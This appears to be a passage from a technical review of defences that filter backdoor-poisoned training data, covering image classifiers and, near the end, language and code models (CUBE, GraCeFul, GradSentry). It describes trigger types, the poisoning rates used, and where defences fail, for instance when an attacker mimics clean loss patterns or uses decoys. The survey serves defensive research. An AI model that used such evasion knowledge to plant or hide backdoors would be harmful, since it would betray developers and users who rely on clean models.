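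Confusion training assumes that a network can still learn the trigger after it has forgotten the ordinary classes. Qi and colleagues tested the method on two attacks that might break this assumption. In the first, the target label depends on the true class. Confusion training found 86.6% of the poison, and the attack worked 5.7% of the time after retraining. In the second, the trigger is a rotation of the image, which adds no new pattern. The method found 83.6% of the poison, and the attack worked 7.2% of the time after retraining. Both attacks already existed, so neither tests the method against poison optimised to defeat it. Qi and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may follow.

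*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that confusion training fails against Narcissus, a clean-label attack from 2023 that optimises its trigger and needs to poison only 0.05% of the whole training set. This may be because the trigger resembles real features of the target class, so the wrong labels make the network forget the trigger along with those features.

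Gao and colleagues also describe ASSET, another proactive method from 2023 that uses a clean reference set. ASSET trains the network to have a low loss on the reference set and a high loss on all the suspect data. The two aims roughly cancel out for clean samples, but nothing offsets the second for poisoned samples, so their loss ends up high. According to Gao and colleagues, ASSET handles many kinds of trigger but fails when the trigger works only on images from certain classes. It also removes many samples from clean data sets.

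### Progressive isolation

Confusion training splits the data several times and uses each split to improve the next. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2024) applies the same principle without a clean reference set. Its method, PIPD, keeps the same network throughout the search and repeatedly improves its estimate of what clean samples look like.

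It begins with the loss threshold from anti-backdoor learning. The 1% of samples with the lowest loss form a suspect set, and the 20% with the highest loss form a provisional clean set. PIPD then compares the two sets in every channel of every convolutional layer. (A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same visual pattern in different parts of the image.) If $f_i(x)$ is the value of channel $i$ for sample $x$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its average and standard deviation in the clean set, the discrepancy is

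$$d_i = \max_{x\,\in\,\text{suspect set}} f_i(x) - (\mu_i + 3\sigma_i)$$

For example, if a channel averages 2 on clean samples with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the highest value among the suspects is 9, the discrepancy is $9 - 3.5 = 5.5$. PIPD selects the channels with the largest discrepancies in each layer and adds up each sample's values in those channels. It splits these totals into a high group and a low group so that both are as compact as possible. It then adds the low group to the clean set and repeats the process with better estimates of $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$, for eight rounds by default.

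Chen, Wu and Zhou use the highest value in the suspect set because a few clean images in such a small set could distort its average. To test this, they had clean images make up as much as 80% of the suspect set. In five attacks, PIPD still found at least 99.6% of the poisoned images and removed at most 0.62% of the clean images.

In the final training stage, PIPD trains normally on the clean group and raises the loss on each isolated sample only while the network still predicts the attacker's label. Anti-backdoor learning keeps raising the loss after the network stops predicting that label, which can damage the network's accuracy.

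With 5% of the whole CIFAR-10 set poisoned (clean-label attacks used a different amount), PIPD found an average of 99.95% of the poisoned images across seven attacks and removed 0.06% of the clean images. After the final training, the attack success rate averaged 0.43% across nine attacks, and clean accuracy was 94.5%. Repeating the split was essential because, after one round, a patch attack still worked 99.8% of the time and a blended attack 98.7%. After three rounds, both worked less than 1% of the time.

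Chen, Wu and Zhou assume the defender knows that the data contains poison. This matters because their method always divides the samples into two groups, so it would put some samples in the suspicious group even if the data set were clean.

### HARVEY: a network that knows the backdoor best

Earlier splitting methods, such as decoupled training, try to identify clean samples. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, argue that identifying poisoned samples is easier. Even a good network has a high loss on difficult clean images, such as a cat half hidden behind a sofa, so these methods confuse them with poisoned samples. A backdoor is usually one simple rule, so a network that has learned this rule and little else should have a low loss on poisoned samples and a high loss on nearly everything else. Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, trains such a network as a reference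 and needs no clean data.

1. Train an ordinary network for 20 epochs. Treat the half of the data with the lowest loss as suspicious and the other half as provisionally clean.
2. Start a new network and train it for 20 rounds. In each round, train it on the suspicious samples for 10 epochs, then raise its loss for one epoch on the provisionally clean samples that it still classifies correctly. Use the result to split the whole data set again, and pass on the more suspicious half of the suspicious group to the next round.
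3. Use the network from the first round to return clean samples to the training set.
4. Train the final network on everything that HARVEY considers clean.

Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned. If they all fall into the suspicious half, they make up 20% of it, compared with 10% of the full dataset. If the next subset has 10,000 images and still includes all of them, their share rises to 50%. The network therefore trains on a higher proportion of poisoned images in each round, while the unlearning step removes what it has learned about ordinary images.

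After 20 rounds, the reference network also gives the target label to many ordinary images of the target class, which puts them in the suspicious group. The third step corrects this with the network from the first round, which has learned less about the backdoor and can still separate most of these images from the poisoned ones.

To split the data, HARVEY uses the reverse cross-entropy loss. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to a sample's existing label and $C$ is a positive constant, this loss is

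$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RCE}} = C(1-p)$$

The threshold is $C/2$, so a sample is suspicious if the network gives its label a probability above 50%. This loss and ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p$, both fall as $p$ rises, so for any one network they rank the samples in the same order. Zhao and Wressnegger consider the new loss better at separating samples, but its practical advantage is that it has an obvious midpoint. In their comparison, they gave cross-entropy a threshold of 5, which makes a sample suspicious if its label has a probability above 0.7%, so it is not surprising that this version discarded more clean images.

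Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY with four defences that also need no clean data. Two are new here. D-ST splits samples by how strongly their representations change when the image is altered, and CBD trains one network to learn the backdoor and a second to be as independent of it as possible. The six attacks poisoned 10% of the whole set, except for a clean-label attack, which poisoned half or all of the target class. The table gives the average attack success rate, followed by the average clean accuracy. (The ResNet18 figures are averages over the six attacks listed in the paper, since its printed averages do not match them.)

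| Defence | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, small network (WRN16-1) | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 93.8% | 99.5%, 89.6% | 99.9%, 57.0% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 11.9%, 88.6% | 5.5%, 82.8% | 17.0%, 47.2% |
| Decoupled training | 68.8%, 91.8% | 39.3%, 69.3% | 100%, 51.4% |
| D-ST | 29.6%, 92.5% | 82.9%, 87.3% | 20.7%, 56.1% |
| CBD | 18.5%, 89.9% | 15.0%, 85.9% | 3.3%, 50.9% |
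| HARVEY | 0.8%, 93.5% | 1.2%, 88.9% | 0.1%, 57.1% |

The results with the small network support Zhao and Wressnegger's argument. The network can still learn a backdoor but has trouble learning the ordinary classes, which hurts methods that try to recognise clean samples. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, decoupled training put more than 95% of the poisoned samples into the half of the data that it treated as clean.

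HARVEY found at least 97% of the poisoned samples in every experiment, including additional tests on GTSRB. It was less precise, and in the patch attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 it removed nearly 4,000 clean images along with all 5,000 poisoned ones. Including the final training, it took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training and 19.25 hours for decoupled training. On clean data sets it reduced accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points.

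Without the unlearning step, clean accuracy under four CIFAR-10 attacks fell to between 81% and 88%, and one attack still worked 8.1% of the time. The step's default weight is 0.01. At 0.015 or above, either accuracy fell or the split stopped working.

### When the backdoor is not the easiest thing to learn

HARVEY works only if the first split concentrates the poison. Zhao and Wressnegger tested an attacker who tries to prevent this by adding many copies of one clean aeroplane picture. The network learns the repeated picture very quickly, so the picture could act as a decoy. The copies made the split less precise in some attacks, and clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, partly because the copies replaced useful images. The attacks still succeeded at most 2.6% of the time.

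An attacker could also make the backdoor itself harder to learn. All six attacks in the main comparison have a single target class, and the paper reports no test in which the target depends on the true class. That kind of attack defeated anti-backdoor learning, which relies on the same difference in learning speed. Very small amounts of poison could also cause trouble, because with 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, even a perfect first split would leave a suspicious half that is 99.4% clean.

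Hou and colleagues argue in *FLARE* that most methods for cleaning data assume a backdoor is easier to learn than ordinary features, which may not be true when there are many target labels. FLARE instead collects unusual activations from all the network's hidden layers, divides the samples into two clusters and treats the more stable cluster as poisoned. This method doesn't require the poisoned samples to have a low loss.

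### The pattern of a sample's loss over time

Gao and colleagues' method, Telltale, detects poisoned samples by how their loss fluctuates from one epoch to the next. They found that poisoned images had lower loss than clean ones when the trigger worked on every class. The loss was often higher when the trigger worked only on certain source classes, and always higher with the Narcissus attack. Selecting samples with low loss would miss these last two kinds of attack.

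1. Train a network in the ordinary way and record the loss on every sample after each epoch. Wait until the loss on validation data levels off, then continue for a fixed number of epochs and keep only the losses from this last stage.
2. Compress each sample's sequence of losses with a small neural network, to remove noise.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which expresses a sequence as a sum of waves with different frequencies.
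4. Group the samples with DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins points in dense regions and can treat the rest as outliers.

For a sequence $z_0, \ldots, z_{T-1}$, the Fourier transform calculates

$$Z_k = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} z_t\, e^{-2\pi i k t/T}$$

The size of $Z_k$ is the amplitude of the wave with frequency $k$, and its angle, or phase, gives the wave's timing. The losses of three samples over four epochs provide an example.

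| Sample | Losses | Amplitudes for $k=0,1,2,3$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0 |
| B | 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0 |
| C | 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.28, 0, 0.28 |

The losses of A and B fluctuate in the same way, one epoch apart. Because they differ in every epoch, A looks closer to C (a distance of 0.28) than to B (0.4). A and B have identical amplitudes, which differ from C's.

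This example is simpler than Telltale, which uses phases as well as amplitudes and transforms the compressed sequence, whose entries need not correspond to particular epochs. The transform adds no information. The full transform preserves distances between sequences up to a constant factor, so any improvement must come from using amplitude and phase as separate features. In Gao and colleagues' plots of one patch attack, the poisoned samples are scattered among the clean ones before the transform. Afterwards, they form a separate dense group if the early epochs are left out.

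Unlike 2-means, DBSCAN can return a single cluster, which matters because most real data sets contain no poison. The defender still has to choose how many neighbours a point needs, and within what distance, to count as part of a dense region. Gao and colleagues require at least four neighbours within a distance of 5.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, Telltale found 99.9% of the poisoned images in a patch attack and 99.8% in a blended-pattern attack, both with 1% of the whole dataset poisoned. It found 97.3% with a warping trigger (5% poisoned) and 97.2% with a trigger that varies from image to image (1% poisoned). It removed at most 0.23% of the clean images in these tests. Gao and colleagues think it missed more poisoned images in the last two attacks because those backdoors were weaker, with success rates of 91% and 86%. Some of the poisoned images may have done little to teach the network the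 backdoor, and so behaved like clean ones.

Telltale needs only a loss for each sample, so it isn't limited to images or classification. Gao and colleagues also tested it on audio, text and regression, where a model predicts a number. Across all their experiments, including those with Narcissus, recall was at least 95.5% and the method removed at most 0.61% of the clean samples.

### What the methods assume

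A clean reference set is the kind of outside knowledge that Khaddaj and colleagues' argument allows. The other three methods don't use one, so they must assume more about how a network responds to poisoned data.

| | Confusion training | PIPD | HARVEY | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reference set | Yes, 250 to 5,000 samples in the tests, labels not needed | No | No | No |
| Poisoning rate | Not needed | Not needed, but poison must be present | Not needed, but the first split must concentrate the poison | Not needed |
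| Single target class | Not needed, though recall was lower with ten | Assumed in the method's reasoning | Used in all main tests | Not needed in principle |
| Main assumption about poison | The network can learn the trigger without the ordinary classes | The trigger strongly activates certain channels | The backdoor is easier to learn than the ordinary classes | The loss on poisoned samples fluctuates differently |
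| Training time | About two ordinary runs, plus final training | A first network, eight rounds of splitting, 20 final epochs | About 1.8 ordinary runs in total | One ordinary run and a small compression network, plus final training |
| Hardest attacks tested | Existing attacks chosen to break its assumption | Adaptive patch attack | Decoy made of repeated clean images | Narcissus |

The accuracy figures in the four papers are hard to compare because the amounts of poison differ so much. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, most attacks poisoned 0.3% of the whole training set in the confusion training paper, 1% in the Telltale paper, 5% in the PIPD paper and 10% in the HARVEY paper. Zhao and Wressnegger did not include PIPD in their comparison, although it also needs no clean data and its reported false positive rate is much lower than HARVEY's.

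## Independent comparisons of the defences, 2022 to 2025

Like most designers of defences, the NONE and HARVEY teams compared their own methods with rival ones. Each team chose the attacks and knew more about tuning its own method than the others. Three other projects tested defences and had less stake in which one did best, but none of them covers NONE, confusion training, PIPD, HARVEY, Telltale or DP-SGD.

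### Eight training-time defences on larger data sets

Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers and ran 16 published defences themselves. Eight of the 16 act before or during training: spectral signatures, anti-backdoor learning, CBD, Trap and Replace, Metasift, Reback, PDB and incompatibility clustering. Metasift tries to pick out a clean subset of the data, and Reback tries to reconstruct the trigger. In PDB, the trainer plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's. Incompatibility clustering comes from the three researchers who developed ISPL.

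The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and the full ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one vision transformer. Four of the five attacks were dirty-label, and their triggers were a patch, a blended image, a warping, and a pattern calculated to mislead networks (AdvDoor). The fifth, Narcissus, was clean-label. Most attacks poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the whole training set, and some runs used no poison. Every defence kept the default settings in its published code. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

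The first table gives averages over the attacks and networks on CIFAR-100. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 74% of the time, and accuracy on unpoisoned data was 80%.

| Defence (CIFAR-100) | Attack success rate, 0.5% poison | Attack success rate, 20% poison | Clean accuracy, 0.5% poison | Clean accuracy, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 8.3% | 68.3% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 17.5% | 55.2% | 48.4% |
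| CBD | 30.4% | 37.8% | 48.0% | 40.6% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 20.7% | 64.6% | 60.5% |
| Reback | 38.4% | 13.3% | 38.8% | 31.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 41.4% | 95.3% | 53.6% | 46.5% |
| Incompatibility clustering | 55.9% | 95.1% | 69.2% | 63.9% |

When the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 20%, Metasift went from having the lowest attack success rate to the fifth lowest, while Reback moved from fifth to first. Both reduce clean accuracy too much to be usable here. PDB offers the best compromise between clean accuracy and attack success at 20% poisoning, but one attack in five still succeeds against it.

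On ImageNet-1K the picture is different again.

| Defence (ImageNet-1K) | Attack success rate, 0.5% poison | Attack success rate, 5% poison | Clean accuracy, 0.5% poison | Clean accuracy, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 0.1% | 0.5% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 1.6% | 11.0% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| CBD | 20.2% | 58.9% | 32.3% | 30.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 83.5% | 97.7% | 14.0% | 15.5% |
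| Anti-backdoor learning | 0.0% | 33.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Reback | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Metasift is the only one of these defences that works on ImageNet-1K, although it was useless on CIFAR-100. PDB and incompatibility clustering have no ImageNet-1K results because they did not finish within 10 hours. The AdvDoor and Narcissus attacks hardly ever succeeded on ImageNet-1K even without a defence, so the evidence for Metasift there comes only from the other three attacks, which are all dirty-label.

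The attack success rates in the last two rows mean little. The clean accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Such a network probably gives every image the same label, so its attack success rate is either 100% or 0%, depending on whether that label is the target. This would explain averages such as 57.1%, which is four sevenths.

Results also depended on the type of network and the trigger. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced the attack success rate to about 7% with DenseNet-121, but only to about 51% with the vision transformer. PDB reduced the success rate of simple triggers to 1% or less on CIFAR-100, while Narcissus was much harder to stop without destroying clean accuracy. But the patch, also a simple attack, still worked 93.8% of the time after incompatibility clustering.

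These results probably make the defences look worse than they are. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings may have weakened several of them. Defences that restart from random weights may also have been at a disadvantage, because they would lose the benefit of any pretraining. The undefended vision transformer reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which normally requires pretraining on a larger data set. Small differences in the tables mean little, because the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences when Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 patch attack ten times.

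### What defence papers usually test

The survey helps to explain why published results had looked so much better. The table gives its counts for the 183 papers.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Tests on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | over 73% |
| Tests on ImageNet-1K | about 20% |
| Considers an attacker who knows the defence | about 58% (55% at AI conferences, 67% at security conferences) |
| Measures how well the attack is hidden | 9 of 183 |
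| Reports running time | about 5% |

Abad and colleagues sometimes overstate these findings. In their conclusion, they say that 73% of defences were tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that most papers use three data sets. In their introduction, they describe tests against attackers who know the defence as almost non-existent, although their own count is 58%. However, that figure doesn't show how hard those attackers tried, and Abad and colleagues did not design attacks against particular defences in their own experiments.

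The survey also criticises the choice of attacks. The patch and blended attacks from 2017 are still the most common, and none of the five most popular attacks is newer than 2021. Most use visible triggers and wrong labels, and only one generates its trigger dynamically. The survey describes clean-label tests as rare but gives no count. A defence that looks for a fixed patch with a wrong label can therefore do well in the usual tests and fail against other attacks.

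### More poison can help the defender

*BackdoorBench* (2022), by Wu, Chen and colleagues, tested eight attacks against nine defences, including activation clustering, spectral signatures, anti-backdoor learning and decoupled training. It also tested each attack with no defence. Using five poisoning rates, four data sets and five networks gave 8,000 combinations in total. An extended version, *BackdoorBench* (2024), reports 11,492. The project is not entirely independent, because Baoyuan Wu also helped to develop decoupled training and D-ST.

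On CIFAR-10, attacks usually became more successful against activation clustering, spectral signatures, D-ST and decoupled training as the poisoning rate rose from 0.1% to 10% of the whole training set. Wu and colleagues think this is because these methods miss more poisoned samples when there are more to find. Anti-backdoor learning could show the opposite pattern. In one clean-label attack, none of the 500 images it isolated were poisoned at a 5% poisoning rate, but all 500 were at 10%. A 10% rate is extreme, since it equals a whole class's worth of images, but the comparison shows that an attack with fewer poisoned images can be harder to stop.

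Networks usually learn triggers quickly, but in some patch attacks in the extended tests, the loss on poisoned images fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, even though the network eventually learned the backdoor. Wu and colleagues suspect that random cropping and similar changes to the images disrupted the small patch. This slower learning is a problem for anti-backdoor learning and could also affect HARVEY's first split.

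The supplement to *BackdoorBench* reports that the results of anti-backdoor learning also differed greatly between five random seeds when little of the training data was poisoned. It describes the method as very effective on Tiny-ImageNet, but in Abad and colleagues' ImageNet-1K tests the method destroyed the models. Different settings may explain much of this disagreement. For Tiny-ImageNet, Wu and colleagues cut the unlearning stage from 20 epochs to four, which gives the unbounded loss on isolated samples less time to damage the network.

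Wu and colleagues otherwise kept each method's settings largely fixed. They argue that searching for the best settings in every test would be unfair, because nobody can tell a defender how to find them in practice. They count a method's sensitivity to its settings as part of its performance.

### Several attacks at once

Nearly all of these tests use one attack per training set, but a large collection of images from the internet could contain poison from several independent attackers. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) put seven attacks into CIFAR-10 at once and six into GTSRB, each with a different target class. In total, they poisoned about 8% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of GTSRB. Without a defence, the network learned all the backdoors to some extent, while clean accuracy stayed at 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 97.1% on GTSRB.

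The attacks sometimes made one another more effective. A single-pixel trigger on GTSRB worked 1% of the time alone and 93% of the time alongside the others. Alex and colleagues suggest that a larger patch in the same corner made the network more sensitive to that area.

They also designed a defence, BaDLoss, for this situation. It assumes only that poisoned samples are learned unusually, whether faster or slower than clean ones. The defender trains a network for 30 epochs and records each sample's losses as a vector $s_i$. The score is the average distance to the 50 nearest vectors, $N_i$, from a clean reference set of 250 samples:

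$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{g\in N_i}\|s_i-g\|_2$$

BaDLoss removes the 40% of samples with the highest scores, then trains a new network. The table compares it with spectral signatures, which removed 15%.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No defence, all seven attacks | Spectral signatures, one attack | Spectral signatures, all seven | BaDLoss, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.6% | 88.6% | 91.5% | 1.7% |
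| Single pixel | 35.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Blended noise | 99.3% | 1.8% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Blended dimples | 96.7% | 1.9% | 99.8% | 4.3% |
| Stripes (clean-label) | 45.4% | 23.5% | 31.5% | 33.5% |
| Narcissus | 99.9% | 33.9% | 94.7% | 7.8% |
| Frequency pattern | 100.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| **Average** | 81.1% | 21.7% | 46.4% | 8.0% |

Spectral signatures failed because it removed the wrong images. It removed 15% of the data, or 7,500 images, when only about 4,000 were poisoned. On GTSRB, its average was 80.8%, compared with 89.2% without a defence. Activation clustering hardly helped on either data set. Anti-backdoor learning left an average of 63.9% on CIFAR-10, but Alex and colleagues had replaced its unlearning stage with removal and retraining because they found unlearning unstable.

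BaDLoss did far better, although this is another comparison run by the designers of the method that did well. They tuned the defences on CIFAR-10 and used the same settings on GTSRB, where attacks on BaDLoss succeeded 10.3% of the time on average, but one succeeded 49.3% of the time. They also acknowledge that an attacker could choose the trigger and amount of poison so that the poisoned samples' losses resemble those of clean samples.

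### Average and worst case

In the test with all seven attacks, the average success rate against spectral signatures was 46.4%. This describes none of the attacks well, since three succeeded more than 90% of the time and three less than 4%.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
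| Defence B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

If the attacker picks an attack at random, the two defences are equally good. An attacker who can try the attacks on a copy of the defence will choose the fifth against B and succeed every time, whereas no attack succeeds against A more than 20% of the time. Several attackers choosing at random are also a greater threat than one. If five attackers each pick one of the five attacks at random, the chance that at least one picks the fifth is $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%.

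A defender therefore needs each attack's success rate, especially the highest. An attack that wasn't tested may still do better. An average can also look low because some of the attacks were weak. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, for example, the warping attack succeeded only about 43% of the time without any defence.

Combining attack success and clean accuracy into one score can hide failures too. Wu and colleagues use the defence effectiveness rate:

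$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{CA}})+1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{CA}}$ are the drops in attack success rate and clean accuracy. A defence that changes neither scores 0.5. A defence that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to zero, but also cuts clean accuracy from 90% to 10%, scores higher, at $(1-0.8+1)/2=0.6$, even though the resulting model is of little practical use.

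### The cost of filtering clean data

Most training sets probably contain no backdoor poison, so a defender who screens everything will usually get the drawbacks of screening without any benefit. Abad and colleagues found that most papers don't discuss these drawbacks, and measured them by running the defences on unpoisoned data.

| Clean accuracy on unpoisoned data | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
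| No defence | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| PDB | 71.6% | did not finish |
| Incompatibility clustering | 69.2% | did not finish |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 14.7% |
| CBD | 44.1% | 31.2% |
| Reback | 28.9% | 0.1% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 70.9% |

If one training set in 100 is poisoned, a defender who always uses spectral signatures on data like CIFAR-100 loses about 11 percentage points of accuracy on each of the 99 clean sets, and the defence may still fail on the poisoned one.

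BaDLoss would discard 20,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images even if all were clean. In tests with one attack at a time, it reduced average clean accuracy from 91.9% to 85.1%. Alex and colleagues warn that such filtering may hurt rare classes most, because a network learns them less steadily and their samples can look suspicious. Rare classes contribute little to overall accuracy, so this loss could be hard to see in that figure.

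Unlike the attack success rate, this loss of accuracy can be estimated without knowing the trigger. A defender can train with and without the defence and compare accuracy for each class on held-out data. However, a defence that barely lowers accuracy when the training data is clean may lower it sharply when the data is poisoned. Anti-backdoor learning did not reduce accuracy on unpoisoned ImageNet-1K, but with 0.5% of the set poisoned, clean accuracy fell to 0.2%.

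## Screening the training data of language models, 2022 to 2026

A language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge corpus, mostly web text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example questions, instructions and answers. An attacker can poison either stage, but most of the filters described so far are for image classifiers and do not transfer easily to language models.

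Activation clustering and spectral signatures are hard to apply to language models because they need class labels, and in a set of questions and answers nearly every answer is different. A backdoored classifier can only give a wrong label, so a defender with ten classes of images can check each one as a possible target. A backdoored language model might insult the user, recommend a dangerous link or run a command, and a defender cannot check every possible output. Training a model just to find the poison, then training another, is also hardly practical when the corpus has hundreds of billions of tokens.

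### Clusters of text

The first text filters avoided some of these problems because they still dealt with classifiers. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) introduced CUBE, a close relative of activation clustering. The defender fine-tunes a model on the suspect data and records each text's representation in the last hidden layer. UMAP compresses each representation to ten numbers while keeping similar texts close together. HDBSCAN then groups the texts into dense clusters without needing a preset number of them. For each label, CUBE keeps only the largest cluster.

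Cui and colleagues tested CUBE on BERT, a language model that researchers often use for classification. They fine-tuned BERT to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with 10% of the whole training set poisoned. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Trigger | No defence | CUBE | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| Added sentence | 100% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
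| Unusual sentence structure | 86.1% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Biblical or other distinctive style | 77.3% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

Even a model trained on clean data gives the attacker's label to many of the triggered sentences, because rewriting a sentence can change or obscure its meaning. Much of the remaining attack success therefore does not come from a backdoor. Attacks based on sentence structure and style still succeeded more than 80% of the time against the other four defences in the comparison, because those defences look for suspicious words.

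Question answering has no such labels. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a text-generating model with seven billion parameters, on four question-answering datasets. The poisoned answers were correct but ended with an invitation to click on a malicious link. With 10% of all samples poisoned, CUBE found every poisoned sample but also discarded much of the clean data. On FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, its F1 score was 39% when the triggers were rare words, so only about a quarter of the samples it removed were poisoned. The clean samples had formed two clusters, and CUBE probably discarded one of them because it keeps only the largest cluster.

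### Spectral signatures for code

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested another filter based on representations, using models that write short descriptions of Python functions. Every poisoned function had the same false description. The trigger was a code change that was fixed, generated at random from a grammar, or adapted to each function.

Researchers who work on code usually score samples along the top ten directions, not just the first, and remove 1.5 times as many samples as they expect to be poisoned. The study varied the number of directions, the share of the data removed and the network that produced the representations.

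The number of directions mattered most when little of the data was poisoned. With 1% of the whole set poisoned, the attacks worked 97.8% of the time on average after filtering with one to three directions, but only 10.8% of the time with ten to fifty. This fits the earlier finding that rare poison may have little effect on the direction of greatest variance. With 5% or 10% poisoned, fewer directions did slightly better on average, but the difference was within the margin of error. In one attack with 5% poison and a grammar-generated trigger, the usual settings left the attack success rate at 100%, while the best settings reduced it to 4.3%.

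The researchers identified the best settings by retraining the model and measuring the attack success rate, which a real defender cannot do. They also looked for a measure of how well a filter protects the model that takes less computation. Recall had a rank correlation with protection of only 0.31 (1 is a perfect match), while the share of retained samples that are clean reached 0.76. A filter with higher recall can still leave more poisoned samples. If 1,000 of 10,000 training samples are poisoned, a recall of 90% leaves 100 of them, but if only 100 are poisoned, a recall of 50% leaves 50. Both measures require knowing which samples are poisoned, so they are more useful to researchers than to defenders.

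In a small test on the newer model Qwen2.5-Coder, 1% of the data was poisoned. Using 50 directions instead of ten halved the success rates of two attacks, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%, but the fixed trigger still worked every time.

### Clustering gradients

Wu and colleagues' own filter, GraCeFul, uses the model as it is before fine-tuning to calculate how each sample would change the last layer, so it does not need a first training run on the poisoned data.

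This layer multiplies the representation $h_t$ at position $t$ by a weight matrix $W$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The results determine the vector $p_t$ of probabilities for the next token. If $e_{y_t}$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 everywhere else, the gradient of a sample's loss with respect to $W$ is

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top$$

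Each term combines the prediction error at one position with the representation at that position. GraCeFul then works as follows:

1. Calculate $G$ for every sample.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which expresses a grid of numbers as a sum of waves. Keep the 1/64 of the result with the lowest frequencies.
3. Compress this to 32 numbers with principal component analysis.
4. Divide the samples into two clusters and discard the smaller one.

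In 12 tests on Llama-2-7B, with four data sets and three attacks, no attack worked after GraCeFul filtered the data. GraCeFul caught at least 98.4% of the poison on three of the data sets. On WebQA, a set of questions from web searches, it missed 11% to 13%, but too little remained to plant a working backdoor. Filtering one data set took 40 minutes, compared with 114 for CUBE and 252 for ordinary fine-tuning.

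Wu and colleagues based GraCeFul on earlier evidence that, at low frequencies, networks learn backdoors faster than ordinary tasks. It is unclear how this applies to $G$, because the order of the tokens in a vocabulary is largely arbitrary. The formula suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the poisoned gradients may share similar terms because every poisoned answer in these tests ends with the same sentence about a link. If so, GraCeFul detects the repeated output more than the trigger, and an attacker who varied the harmful answers might be harder to catch.

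### Scoring each sample separately

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, use the same gradient without clustering. They take one corner of $G$, with an eighth of its rows and an eighth of its columns, and calculate its $k=16$ largest singular values. These values, $\sigma_1,\ldots,\sigma_k$, measure how much of the gradient lies along each of its main directions. Dividing each by their total gives shares $q_j$ that add up to 1, and the sample's score is their normalised spectral entropy:

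$$q_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{k}\sigma_l}, \qquad \bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j \log q_j$$

The score is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all $k$ directions contribute equally. Poisoned samples tend to have high scores.

| | Singular values | Shares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clean sample | 9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.31 |
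| Typical poisoned sample | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.92 |

GradSentry removes every sample that scores above a threshold. To choose the threshold, it fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores. If the curve has two clear peaks, the threshold is the score at the lowest point between the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1. Otherwise it is 0.7. Although GradSentry scores each sample independently, whether it removes a sample usually depends on the other samples' scores.

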